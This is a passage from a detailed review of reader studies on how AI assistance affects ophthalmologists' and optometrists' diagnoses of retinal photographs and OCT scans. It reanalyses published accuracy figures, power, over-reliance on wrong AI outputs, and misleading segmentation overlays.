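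The researchers do not say whether the three tasks used the same 60 photographs, whether readers did the tasks in numerical order, or how much time passed between them. If the photographs were the same, memory and practice could have improved results on the later tasks. If they were different, one set may have been harder than another, since the researchers describe balancing the sets only by grade and by whether the model was right.

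### Accuracy and speed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Djoumessi and colleagues do not state the percentages for moderate disease, but these can be calculated from the other figures. The model alone scored 75% in every row, by design.

| | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate | 78% | 82% | 81% |
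| All images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Average time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Unaided readers called 43% of the healthy eyes and 48% of those with mild retinopathy diseased, so they could barely tell the two groups apart. Two thirds of the eyes had disease, so answering "DR" every time would have scored 67%, better than the ophthalmologists did.

The prediction alone raised accuracy by almost 15 points (*P* = 0.0001), and the boxes added little overall. They may have helped more with mild disease, where the improvement over unaided reading was statistically significant only when readers had the boxes. But the difference in accuracy on mild eyes, 62% without the boxes and 73% with them, could easily be chance (*P* = 0.13). The paper's introduction gives the improvement for mild disease as 17.5%, but that is the gain in percentage points across all images. The gain for mild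 disease was 25 points.

Readers were about a quarter faster with the boxes than without help, while the prediction alone saved no time. Their confidence averaged 3.8 out of 5 unaided and 3.6 with the boxes, a difference that was not significant, whereas confidence had risen in Google's study.

The results by grade show that the readers did not simply copy the model, although their overall accuracy with its prediction on screen was almost the same as the model's. Six readers judged 20 healthy eyes, giving 120 readings in each condition. With the prediction, 101 of these readings were correct, while the model was right in only 90. At least 11 correct answers must therefore have come from the 30 readings in which the model gave a false alarm. By the same reasoning, readers rejected at least 8 of 30 false alarms when they had the boxes. They also caught at least 7 or 8 of the 30 misses on moderate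 eyes in each assisted condition.

These are minimum figures. Readers who saw the model's prediction could have adopted anywhere from none to 19 of its 30 false alarms. For mild disease, the totals are even consistent with readers repeating all of the model's misses.

### Did the wrong answers do harm?

To test for harm, the researchers compared assisted and unaided accuracy on the images the AI got wrong. They found no significant change with the prediction (*P* = 0.32) or with the boxes (*P* = 0.50). The main text gives these *P* values but not the accuracies behind them. According to a supplementary figure's caption, readers did better on the images the AI got right in all three tasks, including the unaided one, so part of the gap between the two sets of images existed without AI help.

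A non-significant result is good evidence of no harm only if the study could have detected harm. The researchers report no formal power calculation, but a rough one is simple. Six readers judging 15 AI-wrong images gives 90 readings per condition. If accuracy is near 50% and every reading is independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 90 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.075

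or 7.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 7.5 ≈ 21 points

The researchers also corrected for comparing three conditions, which raises this to about 24 points. If assistance made readers 10 points worse on images the AI got wrong, a study of this size would detect the loss only about one time in four, even without the correction.

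The calculation is probably optimistic, because six readings of the same photograph are not independent: an image that is hard for one ophthalmologist is likely to be hard for the others. If the correlation between readings of the same image were 0.3 (an invented but plausible figure), 90 readings would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the detectable difference would be about 33 points. The problem would be smaller if all three tasks used the same photographs, since each image's difficulty would then affect every condition alike. The published analysis seems to ignore the correlation, because its confidence interval for unaided accuracy, 56.0% to 66.0%, matches what 360 independent readings would give.

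The *P* values also give a rough idea of how much accuracy changed. After correction for three comparisons, a *P* value of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, or roughly 10 points. The value for the boxes corresponds to about 8 points. The two assisted conditions hardly differed (*P* = 0.95), so both changes must have been in the same direction, but the *P* values cannot show which. The caption's wording, that assistance "does not make it worse", could describe an improvement or a non-significant fall.

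The direction of the 10-point change in accuracy matters a great deal. If accuracy fell, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 5. If it rose, the interval would run from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 25, and the study would be fairly good evidence against a large loss.

This reconstruction depends on the published *P* values, and at least one of them looks wrong. The paper reports *P* < 0.0001 for the difference in accuracy between the two assisted conditions on images the AI got right. But overall, those conditions differ by only 10 correct answers out of 360, and almost none of that difference can come from the images the AI got wrong. The difference on the images it got right is therefore about 4 percentage points, which is too small to give such a low *P* value with 270 readings per condition.

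Another problem is that the study combines false positives and misses. Readers might be good at rejecting false alarms, where a box gives them something to check, but still be too easily reassured by a "No DR" prediction, and the combined result could not show this. Each condition has only 30 readings of false positives and 60 of misses. By the same simple calculation, the smallest reliably detectable differences would be about 36 points for false positives and 26 for misses. IRCAI's project listing, *Interpretable AI for Safer and Faster Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025), links to a public repository, so other researchers may be able to analyze the two kinds of error separately.

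Readers still gave 53 more correct answers overall with the prediction than without it. If they lost 25 points on the images the AI got wrong, they must have gained about 28 points on those it got right to reach that total. The break-even AI accuracy would then be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.28), or about 47%. The model was right on 75% of the images in the study and on about 91% of its test set. The assistance could therefore be well worth having even if it causes some errors that the doctors would not have made alone.

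Djoumessi and colleagues also report that readers did not slow down on images the model got wrong. On those images, they were faster with the boxes than with the prediction alone (*P* = 0.003). The researchers count this as a slight benefit, and it may be one if the boxes let readers dismiss false alarms quickly. But it could also mean that readers stopped searching too soon. Most of the model's errors were missed disease, and in those cases the patient needs a longer search.

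### False alarms on eyes with real lesions

Some of the model's "errors" may have been errors in the reference standard. The researchers showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the reference standard graded as healthy but the model had confidently called diseased. Boxes on the photographs marked the evidence. A few boxes contained something unrelated to diabetes. In one eye, for example, one clinician saw opacities in the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye, and the other saw inflammatory cells there.

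More typically, the boxes contained signs of retinopathy such as microaneurysms or hard exudates. Djoumessi and colleagues say that these were too few or too mild for a clinical diagnosis. That is hard to reconcile with the international scale, which grades retinopathy as mild if there are only microaneurysms and as moderate if there are hard exudates. In one of the published examples, both clinicians identified microaneurysms and hard exudates. In two others, one clinician called the eye diseased and the other called it healthy because it had only a single microaneurysm.

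This is weak evidence about how many reference grades were wrong. The boxes showed the clinicians where to look and may have made an ambiguous dot seem more like a lesion. The researchers describe no comparison with boxed patches from eyes that the model had correctly cleared, so it is unclear how often the clinicians would have found "microaneurysms" there. Still, Krause and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement over one or two red dots among retina specialists.

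If the reader study's false positives included eyes like these, the scoring would have penalised some good readings. Suppose an eye labelled healthy has one real microaneurysm. An unaided reader who overlooks it and answers "No DR" is marked correct, while an assisted reader who finds it inside a box and answers "DR" is marked wrong. The study would record that the assisted reader adopted a false positive and did worse on an image the AI got wrong, even though the boxes had helped that reader see the eye more accurately. Label errors can therefore make assistance look more harmful than it is, and may also help explain why experienced ophthalmologists scored so poorly on the eyes labelled healthy.

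### "Green" images in a Danish hospital

In a reader study, clinicians know that someone will score every answer, but in a busy clinic they have to decide how long to spend on an image, and the AI output can affect that decision. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, studied this at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark by interviewing seven ophthalmologists and observing three of them at work for about four hours each.

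The hospital had used a commercial system for detecting microaneurysms and haemorrhages since 2018. For each patient, the doctor received ten photographs without markings, followed by the same ten with the system's output. Green, yellow or red bars showed how many lesions the system had found, with yellow meaning one to three, and black outlines marked the lesions. Patients waited at the hospital for their results, and the doctor had an hour to finish each case.

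The doctors knew the system made mistakes. It often marked harmless pigment as a lesion, and it sometimes left an image green when there were microaneurysms or haemorrhages in it. One doctor said she could not rely on it entirely, because it had given a green label to an image with a large tumour and might miss other severe cases. The system's makers had not trained it to detect tumours. Another doctor said its performance was too poor for him to ignore the green images.

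Even so, the colours changed how the doctors worked. When all of a patient's images were green, they spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. The doctor who said he could not ignore green images also said he went through them quickly when every image was green. He was unsure what determined each colour. Others described the green labels as reassuring, and two said they paid more attention to yellow and red images.

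Bach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. Their observations suggest a plausible way for a doctor to miss the same lesion as the system. If the system overlooks a lesion, the image stays green, and the doctor spends a third of the usual time on it. But they did not count missed lesions or compare the doctors' accuracy with and without the colours, so the study shows that the output affected the doctors' attention but not how often this led to an error. Most all-green patients presumably have healthy eyes, and a shorter look at a healthy eye may do no harm.

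### Asking the doctor first

Bach and colleagues then built a prototype that hid the AI output until the doctor had entered an assessment. The next step depended on both the doctor's assessment and the AI output.

| Doctor's assessment | AI's assessment | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Doctor writes down the reasons, then sees the AI's markings |
| Normal | Abnormal | Doctor sees the AI's markings and can reconsider |
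| Abnormal | Normal | Doctor writes down the reasons, then learns that the AI found nothing |
| Normal | Normal | A message confirms that the AI found nothing |

When the AI misses a lesion, the prototype's only safeguard is the doctor's first, independent look. If the doctor misses the lesion too, the final message confirms the mistake. If the doctor finds it, having written down the reasons might make it easier to stand by the correct answer.

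Six ophthalmologists tried the prototype, five of whom had taken part in the interviews. Three thought it would improve diagnostic accuracy but slow them down. The other three could not imagine their diagnoses becoming more accurate. Four thought the most useful part was the second row of the table, where the AI flags something the doctor may have missed. Some disliked feeling that the system was checking their work, which one compared to a janitor lecturing an executive.

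The doctors' main objection was time. Two relied on the colours for a quick overview and did not want to lose them. The other four did not mind losing them because they ignored the output or looked at it only after reading the images. Several doctors thought writing down reasons was extra work because they already recorded their findings in the patient's notes.

Giving a provisional answer before seeing the AI's may add less time than they feared. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment in which 19 radiologists read X-rays either with the AI output on screen from the start or after giving a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often and took no longer. But the Danish doctors saved time by looking less carefully at green images, and they would lose that saving if they had to assess each image independently first. Bach and colleagues suggest using such checks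 periodically instead of on every case. They did not test whether this, or any part of the prototype, reduces errors.

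## Optometrists reading OCT scans with ambiguous and incorrect AI diagnoses

The doctors in the studies discussed so far searched photographs for a single disease. An OCT scan of the central retina can show many diseases, some urgent and some harmless, and in the UK an optometrist often reads it. In *Impact of optical coherence tomography on diagnostic decision‐making by UK community optometrists*, the share of cases that optometrists classified correctly rose by about 20% when they saw OCT scans as well as photographs.

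In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) gave 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London 30 cases to diagnose, some with help from an AI system. They deliberately included many cases in which the system was wrong or undecided. The optometrists were right less often with the AI diagnosis than without it, and least often when they also saw the system's coloured map of the tissues in the scan. Some of the extra errors came in cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly, apparently because the map drew attention to harmless findings.

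### A tissue map, then a diagnosis

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe the system, which DeepMind and Moorfields developed together. It has two stages:

1. A segmentation network takes the scan, a stack of 128 cross-sectional slices, and gives every point one of 15 labels. These cover normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid, and faults in the image. The result is a tissue map.
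2. A classification network takes the tissue map and produces a probability for each of several retinal diseases, along with one of four referral suggestions, from observation only to urgent.

The first network was trained on 877 scans, with the tissues outlined by hand by eye specialists on about three slices from each. The second was trained on the tissue maps of 14,884 scans, paired with clinical labels for the patients.

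Splitting the task did not make the system more accurate, as a single network that went straight from scan to referral had the same error rate, 5.5%. But it made the system easier to adapt to another manufacturer's machine. The original system made the wrong referral decision on 46.6% of scans from that machine, and retraining the first network alone reduced this to 3.4%. Clinicians can also look at the tissue map, which De Fauw and colleagues expected to be particularly useful in ambiguous cases. They thought it might help clinicians dismiss a diagnosis when the segmentation had obviously failed.

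Unlike the heatmaps in the Google study, the tissue map is the second network's input. But the map does not show how much each finding counted towards the diagnosis. A small patch labelled as a membrane, for example, may have made almost no difference.

### Three sets of ten cases

All 30 optometrists worked at Moorfields, and none had used the system before. The researchers classed half of them as more experienced, based on their work in clinics for retinal disease. For every case, the optometrists saw the patient's age, sex and visual acuity, a fundus photograph, and the full OCT scan, which they could scroll through slice by slice. They then chose the most probable diagnosis from ten options.

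For ten of the cases, they saw nothing else. For another ten, they also saw a bar chart of the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis and each referral option. For the last ten, they saw the same chart and a segmentation overlay, the tissue map laid in colour over each slice.

The study used errors that the AI had actually made. Carmichael and colleagues took their cases from the 997 patients on whom De Fauw and colleagues had tested the system, and picked a disproportionate number in which its output was wrong or ambiguous. An output was ambiguous if it gave more than one diagnosis a high probability. A consultant ophthalmologist judged the scan itself to be ambiguous in half of the cases. The optometrists learned nothing about the system's accuracy until they had finished.

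The researchers matched the three sets by diagnosis and difficulty. Every optometrist read all 30 cases, and three groups read the sets in different orders. Varying the order was sensible, because readers did better on the first set they saw than on the third. However, each set always came with the same display, so any difference in difficulty that the matching missed would look like an effect of the AI.

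### Correct answers with and without the AI

The table shows how many of the optometrists' answers agreed with the reference standard. The last row shows how many matched the AI's wrong diagnosis.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| AI-right cases | Not reported | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
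| AI-wrong cases | Not reported | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Same wrong diagnosis as the AI | Not reported | 58 of 90 (64%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |

All three differences in the top row are statistically significant. The difference between no AI and the AI diagnosis was barely significant (*P* = 0.049), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the three cases of epiretinal membrane.

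The tests also make the differences look more certain than they are, because they compare the optometrists' totals, which allows for variation among readers but not among scans. Each column has 300 answers but only ten scans. If one scan in the second set was hard enough that 11 readers got it right instead of 29, that scan alone would account for the drop from 242 to 224 correct answers.

Even if the drop is real, its size depends on the share of AI-wrong cases that the researchers chose.

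### Why 28% is not a loss

With the AI diagnosis on screen, the right–wrong gap was 67 points. When the AI was wrong, the optometrists gave its diagnosis in nearly two thirds of their answers. They might often have made the same mistakes unaided, since the consultant found many of the scans ambiguous.

Measuring the loss would require the unaided accuracy on the matching cases in the "no AI" set, which the paper does not give. It probably cannot be calculated from the deposited data either. The catalogue record, *Quantitative data analysed for the paper titled* (Carmichael, Blandford and colleagues, 2024), lists each reader's total correct diagnoses, number of agreements with the AI, trust ratings, and confidence in each case, but does not mention individual diagnoses.

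The published totals give a rough lower limit on the loss in accuracy when the AI was wrong. This assumes that the "no AI" set also had seven cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly and three that it had got wrong, as the matching suggests. For two of the seven, Carmichael and colleagues report 28 and 29 correct unaided answers out of 30. The other five can have produced at most 150, for a total of no more than 207. At least 35 of the 242 correct answers must then have come from the three cases the AI got wrong. Unaided accuracy on those three would have been at least 39%, and the loss with the AI diagnosis at least 11 points.

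This minimum assumes that unaided readers did almost perfectly on the seven easier cases, with 207 correct answers compared with 199 when readers had a correct AI diagnosis. That seems unlikely. If a correct diagnosis did no harm, unaided readers had at most 199 correct answers on those cases and at least 43 on the other three. The loss was then at least 18 of 90 answers, or 20 percentage points.

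A substantial loss is quite plausible, but the calculation depends entirely on how the scans were matched. It compares three scans with three others, so one unusually difficult scan could produce the same result. The table also does not separate the kinds of error. An optometrist who agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis may have accepted a false positive, missed a disease the AI also missed, or mistaken one disease for another.

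### Twenty per cent wrong, or thirty

According to the abstract, 20% of the AI outputs were incorrect and 40% were ambiguous. But in the table, 90 of the 300 answers (30%) are for cases the AI got wrong, or three cases in each set of ten.

Carmichael and colleagues do not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that each set had two clearly wrong outputs and four ambiguous ones, and that in one of the four, the diagnosis with the highest probability was not the reference diagnosis. The researchers would then have counted that case as incorrect when they divided all cases into "AI correct" and "AI incorrect".

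An ambiguous output is hard to score because the system does not have to choose between diseases. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Clinical Trial Recruitment in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* explains that the system gives separate probabilities for diseases that can exist together, and thresholds then turn each into a yes or a no. In a hypothetical example, an eye scores 0.90 for one disease and 0.85 for another, and both may be present. But the optometrists had to name a single diagnosis, so if the reference standard was the second disease, the output would count as wrong even though it included that disease. The 90 answers may therefore include 30 on a case where the correct diagnosis had the second-highest bar on the chart. An optometrist who followed the highest bar in that case made a different kind of mistake from one who followed a confident wrong answer.

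### A correct diagnosis with a misleading overlay

On cases the AI diagnosed correctly, the optometrists gave 25 fewer correct answers with the overlay than without it. Carmichael and colleagues looked for matched cases in which the optometrists did noticeably worse on the overlay set than on the other two sets. They describe two such cases, which together account for 16 of the 25-answer difference.

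The first scan was of a normal eye, and the AI diagnosis was "normal". But the overlay had small areas of dark blue, the colour for epiretinal membrane (a thin sheet of tissue on the surface of the retina). Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane, and 23 called the eye normal. The matched scan in the "AI diagnosis" set had very similar bright areas on the retinal surface, with no colour on them, and 29 of the 30 called that eye normal.

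The second patient had age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. In the dry form, patches of retina waste away. In the wet form, new blood vessels grow under the retina and may leak fluid. De Fauw and colleagues list these vessels as the main reason for an urgent referral. The reference standard and the AI diagnosis were both "dry", but the overlay coloured some small dark pockets above the wasted area light blue, its colour for fluid within the retina. Eleven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed wet disease, and 19 diagnosed dry. On each of the two matched scans without an overlay, 29 of the 30 diagnosed dry.

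The colours probably changed the optometrists' minds, but this is an inference. The scans came from different patients, so the one with the overlay may simply have looked more like wet disease. However, in both assisted scans the pigmented layer beneath the retina had lifted in places, which can be a sign of the wet form. The lifting was more marked in the scan *without* the overlay, yet almost every reader diagnosed that eye correctly. The researchers also picked these cases after seeing the results, and because the optometrists took part online, nobody watched them work or asked for their reasons.

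Both errors probably have the same origin. The people who outlined tissues for the segmentation network were required by protocol to mark any trace of a membrane, even one of no clinical importance. The diagnoses that trained the classification network came from clinicians, who would normally record a membrane only if it mattered to the patient. The system can therefore mark a trace of membrane with a blue patch and show the word "normal" on the same screen. Neither output is necessarily a mistake, but nothing on the screen explained the difference, and a careful reader could easily take the blue patch for a finding that the diagnosis had overlooked.

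The display may have made this worse. De Fauw and colleagues run five versions of the segmentation network, which tend to disagree where the scan is unclear. They suggest showing clinicians all five results so that doubtful regions stand out, but the optometrists saw only an average. Carmichael and colleagues do not report whether the versions disagreed about the blue areas in these two eyes. If the versions did disagree, the optometrists could not have known.

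The first error would probably waste an appointment. An ophthalmologist in *Implementing a teleophthalmology referral platform in routine practice* gave a lone epiretinal membrane as an example of an unnecessary referral that optometrists still make. The second error could send a patient with dry disease to hospital as an urgent case.

An analysis limited to cases where the AI was wrong would miss these errors, because the AI's final diagnosis was right. They resemble the extra false alarms on healthy eyes in the Google and Mexican studies. The published averages from those studies could not show what readers had reacted to, but in this study at least two scans had coloured areas that corresponded to the wrong answers.

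The overlay made no significant difference when the AI was wrong (*P* = 0.24). With it, readers gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 53 times instead of 58, and the correct one slightly more often. De Fauw and colleagues had hoped the overlay would help readers recognise a wrong diagnosis, but any such effect was too small to detect with three cases.

### Experience and trust

The more experienced optometrists were more confident, but experience had no significant effect on accuracy (*P* = 0.24) or on how often readers agreed with the AI. The paper's table gives *P* = 0.080 for agreement, which would be close to significant, but the *F* value beside it, 0.065, corresponds to a *P* of about 0.80. The decimal point is probably misplaced.

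Carmichael and colleagues suggest, partly from a study of skin cancer diagnosis, that wrong outputs influence all users equally. Their own data are too limited to establish this. They do not divide the AI-wrong cases by experience, and doing so would leave only 45 answers per group for each display, on three scans. The range of experience was also narrow at the lower end, since even the less experienced group worked at a specialist eye hospital. Experiments with planted errors in glaucoma and keratitis address the question more directly.

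Less experienced readers reported more trust in the AI (*P* = 0.038) but did not agree with it measurably more often. After the set with the AI diagnosis alone, 13 of the 30 optometrists said they trusted the outputs, 16 were neutral, and only one distrusted them, although three of the ten diagnoses they had just seen were wrong.

The overlay raised trust (*P* = 0.029) and lowered agreement. Across right and wrong cases, readers gave the AI's diagnosis in 257 of 300 answers without the overlay and 227 with it. Carmichael and colleagues think the overlay may have made the system seem more transparent. The two results are less contradictory than they appear, because readers rated their trust in the AI's outputs as a whole, including the overlay. A reader who diagnosed wet disease because they believed the overlay's blue pockets would be trusting one output while disagreeing with another. Counting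 only agreement with the diagnosis would class that reader as independent of the AI, although they may have relied on its overlay.

### How far the reference standard can be trusted

Carmichael and colleagues have doubts about their own scoring. The reference standard was the diagnosis an ophthalmologist made when examining the patient. They write that both "normal" and "epiretinal membrane" are acceptable answers for an eye with a trace of membrane, and they think even specialists might read the two overlay cases differently from the reference standard.

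These doubts could remove most of the difference between the two assisted displays. If the seven diagnoses of a membrane and the eleven of wet disease all counted as correct, the overlay total would rise from 204 to 222, compared with 224 without the overlay. The evidence that overlays make optometrists less accurate therefore depends on how one scores two scans. Whichever answers were right, there is still evidence that overlays change optometrists' diagnoses, because eleven of 30 readers diagnosed wet disease in one eye and at most one did so in each matched eye.

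The eleven diagnoses of wet disease, though, are more likely to have been real errors than the seven diagnoses of membrane. Whether a trace of membrane deserves a diagnosis depends on where the reader sets the threshold, and those seven readers may have reported something that was really there. Wet disease usually progresses and needs treatment. De Fauw and colleagues had checked these patients' diagnoses against their full clinical notes, including later visits, where wet disease would probably have shown up.

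If the reference diagnosis was mistaken in a case where the AI was marked wrong, an optometrist who rightly agreed with the AI could again appear to over-rely on it. Such mistakes are plausible because eight experts who assessed De Fauw and colleagues' test patients with all the available information agreed on only 63.5% of cases, and Carmichael and colleagues chose cases that were more ambiguous than usual.

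A later trial of the same system shows how much its measured accuracy can depend on the reference standard. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, tested it on 204 people whom UK optometrists suspected of having retinal disease. Its sensitivity was 96.4% and its specificity only 20.0% when compared with clinicians' decisions about who needed a referral. The published percentages imply that it recommended about 191 referrals, of which about 28 were unnecessary by the clinicians' standard. All of its referrals were justified under a second standard, which applied the system's own referral rules. In a separate article on the trial, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the researchers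 attribute the system's weaker results mainly to the difference between fixed rules and clinical judgement. The clinicians also knew the patients' histories and preferences, while the system had only the scans.

The trial also suggests that optometrists may meet wrong outputs more often than Carmichael and colleagues imply when they call them rare. Their description fits the system's results on the hospital's own patients, but in the trial, Sharma and colleagues report that the system detected only 68.1% of the retinal diagnoses in the clinicians' standard and 82.6% of those in the rule-based one. These figures do not translate directly into a share of AI-wrong cases, because one patient can have several diagnoses. They suggest, though, that among patients referred from high-street practices, an optometrist could see the system disagree with a hospital clinician quite often, perhaps almost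 as often as in Carmichael and colleagues' deliberately difficult cases.

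## Junior ophthalmologists and general physicians reading for several retinal diseases

The optometrists in Carmichael and colleagues' study had to choose one diagnosis for each eye. When readers can name several diseases, they may record a wrong AI label beside a right one, and whether that counts as an error depends on the scoring. *The performance of a deep learning system in assisting junior ophthalmologists* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in China. AI assistance improved the doctors' performance by 12 points on one score and worsened it by 16 points on another.

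### Nine junior doctors and 13 diseases

The trial used 1,493 fundus photographs from 748 outpatients at five hospitals. The 13 diseases included referable diabetic retinopathy, suspected glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve), two forms of macular degeneration, and macular hole (a gap in the central retina). Readers could give an image up to three labels, listing the most important first, and used "other abnormalities" for anything not on the list.

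The nine readers had three to five years of clinical experience and no subspecialty training. Each labelled photographs from their own hospital without AI, then labelled the same photographs a week later, in a new order, with the AI's labels on screen. The unaided reading, which served as the comparison, always came first, and the readers may still have remembered unusual eyes after only a week.

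For the reference standard, five retina specialists labelled every image separately, and a label was final if at least three of them agreed. A panel of six discussed the remaining images, and if they still disagreed, the most experienced member decided.

The main measure, "diagnostic consistency", counts an image as correct if at least one label matches the standard.

| Measure | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone |
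|---|---|---|---|
| At least one label right | 72.9% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| First-listed label right | 68.3% | 72.6% | Not reported |
| All labels exactly right | 60.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the fall in the last row to the AI's tendency to give an image more labels. An extra wrong label cannot lower the first score but always counts as an error in the last. They chose the first score because they think any disease in the photograph is reason enough to refer the patient.

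### What the extra labels were

The counts below come from converting Li and colleagues' percentages back into images.

| Label | Images with the condition | Found: unaided → assisted | False labels: unaided → assisted | False labels: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referable diabetic retinopathy | 165 | 144 → 157 | 36 → 86 | 155 |
| Epiretinal membrane | 83 | 63 → 80 | 34 → 121 | 166 |
| Atrophic (dry) macular degeneration | 77 | 39 → 66 | 47 → 131 | 156 |
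| Suspected glaucoma | 36 | 18 → 32 | 79 → 108 | 147 |
| Macular hole | 29 | 29 → 27 | 22 → 30 | 72 |
| Other abnormalities | 328 | 189 → 203 | 170 → 337 | 308 |

With the AI, the juniors found 13 more cases of referable retinopathy but wrongly reported it in 50 more images. They still rejected at least 69 of the AI's 155 false labels for it. They also found 17 more cases of epiretinal membrane and wrongly reported it in 87 more images. The vague label "other abnormalities" caused the most trouble, and the assisted doctors wrongly applied it more often than the AI did.

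Macular hole is the only one of the 13 diseases that the juniors found less often with the AI's help. They found all 29 cases unaided but 27 with the AI, which also found 27 on its own. They probably dropped two correct labels because the AI did not show them, but the totals do not prove that the doctors and the AI missed the same two eyes.

### The 888 changed images

Li and colleagues then compared each doctor's two readings. The labels differed on 888 images (59.4%), and the change followed the AI's suggestion on 801 (53.5%). They report that doctors corrected a wrong label more often than they replaced a correct one. They chart the split for each disease but give no totals in the text for either kind of change.

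The published scores imply that in at least 226 images a doctor replaced an exactly right answer with one that included an error suggested by the AI. This assumes that an image labelled normal had no other label. The number of images with exactly the right labels fell from 903 to 660 overall but rose from 320 to 390 among healthy images, so it must have fallen from 583 to 270 among diseased ones. At least 313 diseased images therefore went from exactly right to partly or wholly wrong labels. Only 87 of the 888 changes did not follow the AI, which leaves at least 226 that did.

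The same scores give a rough estimate of the loss on images the AI got wrong. By the exact-match rule, there were 896 of these. If the AI's exactly right outputs did no net harm, the whole fall of 243 correct answers came from those 896 images, a loss of at least 27 percentage points. Doctors who label an image twice will change some answers even without AI, but this is unlikely to cause such a large fall, and practice should have raised their scores.

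Many of these errors would make little difference to the patient. A patient with real retinopathy and a falsely reported membrane would be referred to a specialist either way. The first-listed label, which the doctors considered the most important, was also right more often with the AI than without it.

Li and colleagues illustrate four cases in which juniors overruled the AI. In one, the doctor accepted the AI's label of "other abnormalities" but rejected its label of atrophic macular degeneration. In two, the doctors ignored the AI's extra labels and kept their original diagnosis. In the last, the doctor kept a diagnosis that conflicted with the AI's. They write that juniors mostly overruled the AI on images that were atypical or had features of several diseases, which were hard for the AI to classify but seemed obvious to the doctors. They do not count how often this happened, and four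 chosen examples cannot show how often juniors failed to overrule the AI when they should have.

### False alarms and misses that the doctors repeated

Another analysis in the paper can be used to count adopted errors on a simpler question, whether the eye is healthy. Li and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI's "normal" were final and doctors judged only the remaining images. A healthy eye would then get a false alarm only if both the AI and the assisted doctor called it abnormal.

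The AI alone raised false alarms on 61 of the 477 healthy images. The juniors repeated 49 of these and rejected the other 12. They also raised 38 false alarms on healthy images that the AI had correctly cleared. The same method suggests that they repeated about 33 of the AI's roughly 44 misses and caught about 11. The figures for misses are approximate because the paper's totals differ by three images between analyses.

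The juniors accepted 49 of the AI's 61 false alarms, a high rate (80%), but their unaided answers on those images are not in the paper. Without the AI, they raised false alarms on 157 healthy images in total. If the AI added no false alarms on the 61 images, the juniors must have called 80% of them abnormal unaided, compared with only 26% of the other healthy images. This could happen if the same harmless features misled both the doctors and the AI, but it seems more likely that the AI caused some of the 49 errors.

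Even so, the doctors raised fewer false alarms on healthy eyes overall, 87 with assistance compared with 157 without it. The AI correctly cleared most healthy eyes, and the doctors usually accepted those results too.

### From changed answers to adopted errors

A count of changed answers omits doctors who keep a right answer when the AI is wrong and doctors whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one. Both groups matter for measuring over-reliance. The count also combines images the AI read correctly with images it misread, so if the AI is usually right, corrections will outnumber new errors even when doctors follow every AI error.

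*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, a preprint by Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), gives enough figures to show how large the difference can be. Their system, ReVision, is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. It learned from 485,980 fundus photographs and the reports specialists wrote about them.

In the reader study, 33 ophthalmologists each judged 154 photographs, choosing one of 21 conditions for each. They first answered unaided, then saw the AI's five most probable diseases, its five most probable lesions and heatmaps, and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Of the changed answers, 70.4% corrected an error, 6.3% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 23.3% went from one wrong answer to another.

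Guo and colleagues give percentages rather than counts, but the counts follow from them. There were 5,082 readings, and if *M* is the number of changed answers, the net gain is

(0.704 − 0.063) × *M* = (0.732 − 0.584) × 5,082

so *M* is about 1,173. Their percentages for unchanged answers then complete the table.

| What the doctor did | Readings (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to a right one | 826 |
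| Changed a right answer to a wrong one | 74 |
| Changed one wrong answer to another | 273 |
| Kept a right answer, and the AI agreed | 2,756 |
| Kept a right answer against a wrong AI suggestion | 137 |
| Kept a wrong answer although the AI offered a better one | 762 |
| Kept a wrong answer that the AI reinforced | 254 |

The counts reproduce the published unaided accuracy of 58.4%, which is a good sign that the reconstruction is correct.

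Doctors whose first answer was right faced a wrong AI suggestion about 211 times, assuming that the AI was wrong whenever a right answer was overturned. They kept their answer 137 times and gave it up 74 times, or 35%. Those 74 decisions make up only 6.3% of all changes, which also include 826 corrections, so the 6.3% understates how often doctors gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

Neither percentage measures the doctors' overall loss of accuracy on images where the AI's first suggestion was wrong. Calculating that loss would also require the number of wrong answers the doctors corrected on those images. They could make such corrections by picking the right disease from lower down the AI's list of five, but the published percentages do not separate these corrections from the rest.

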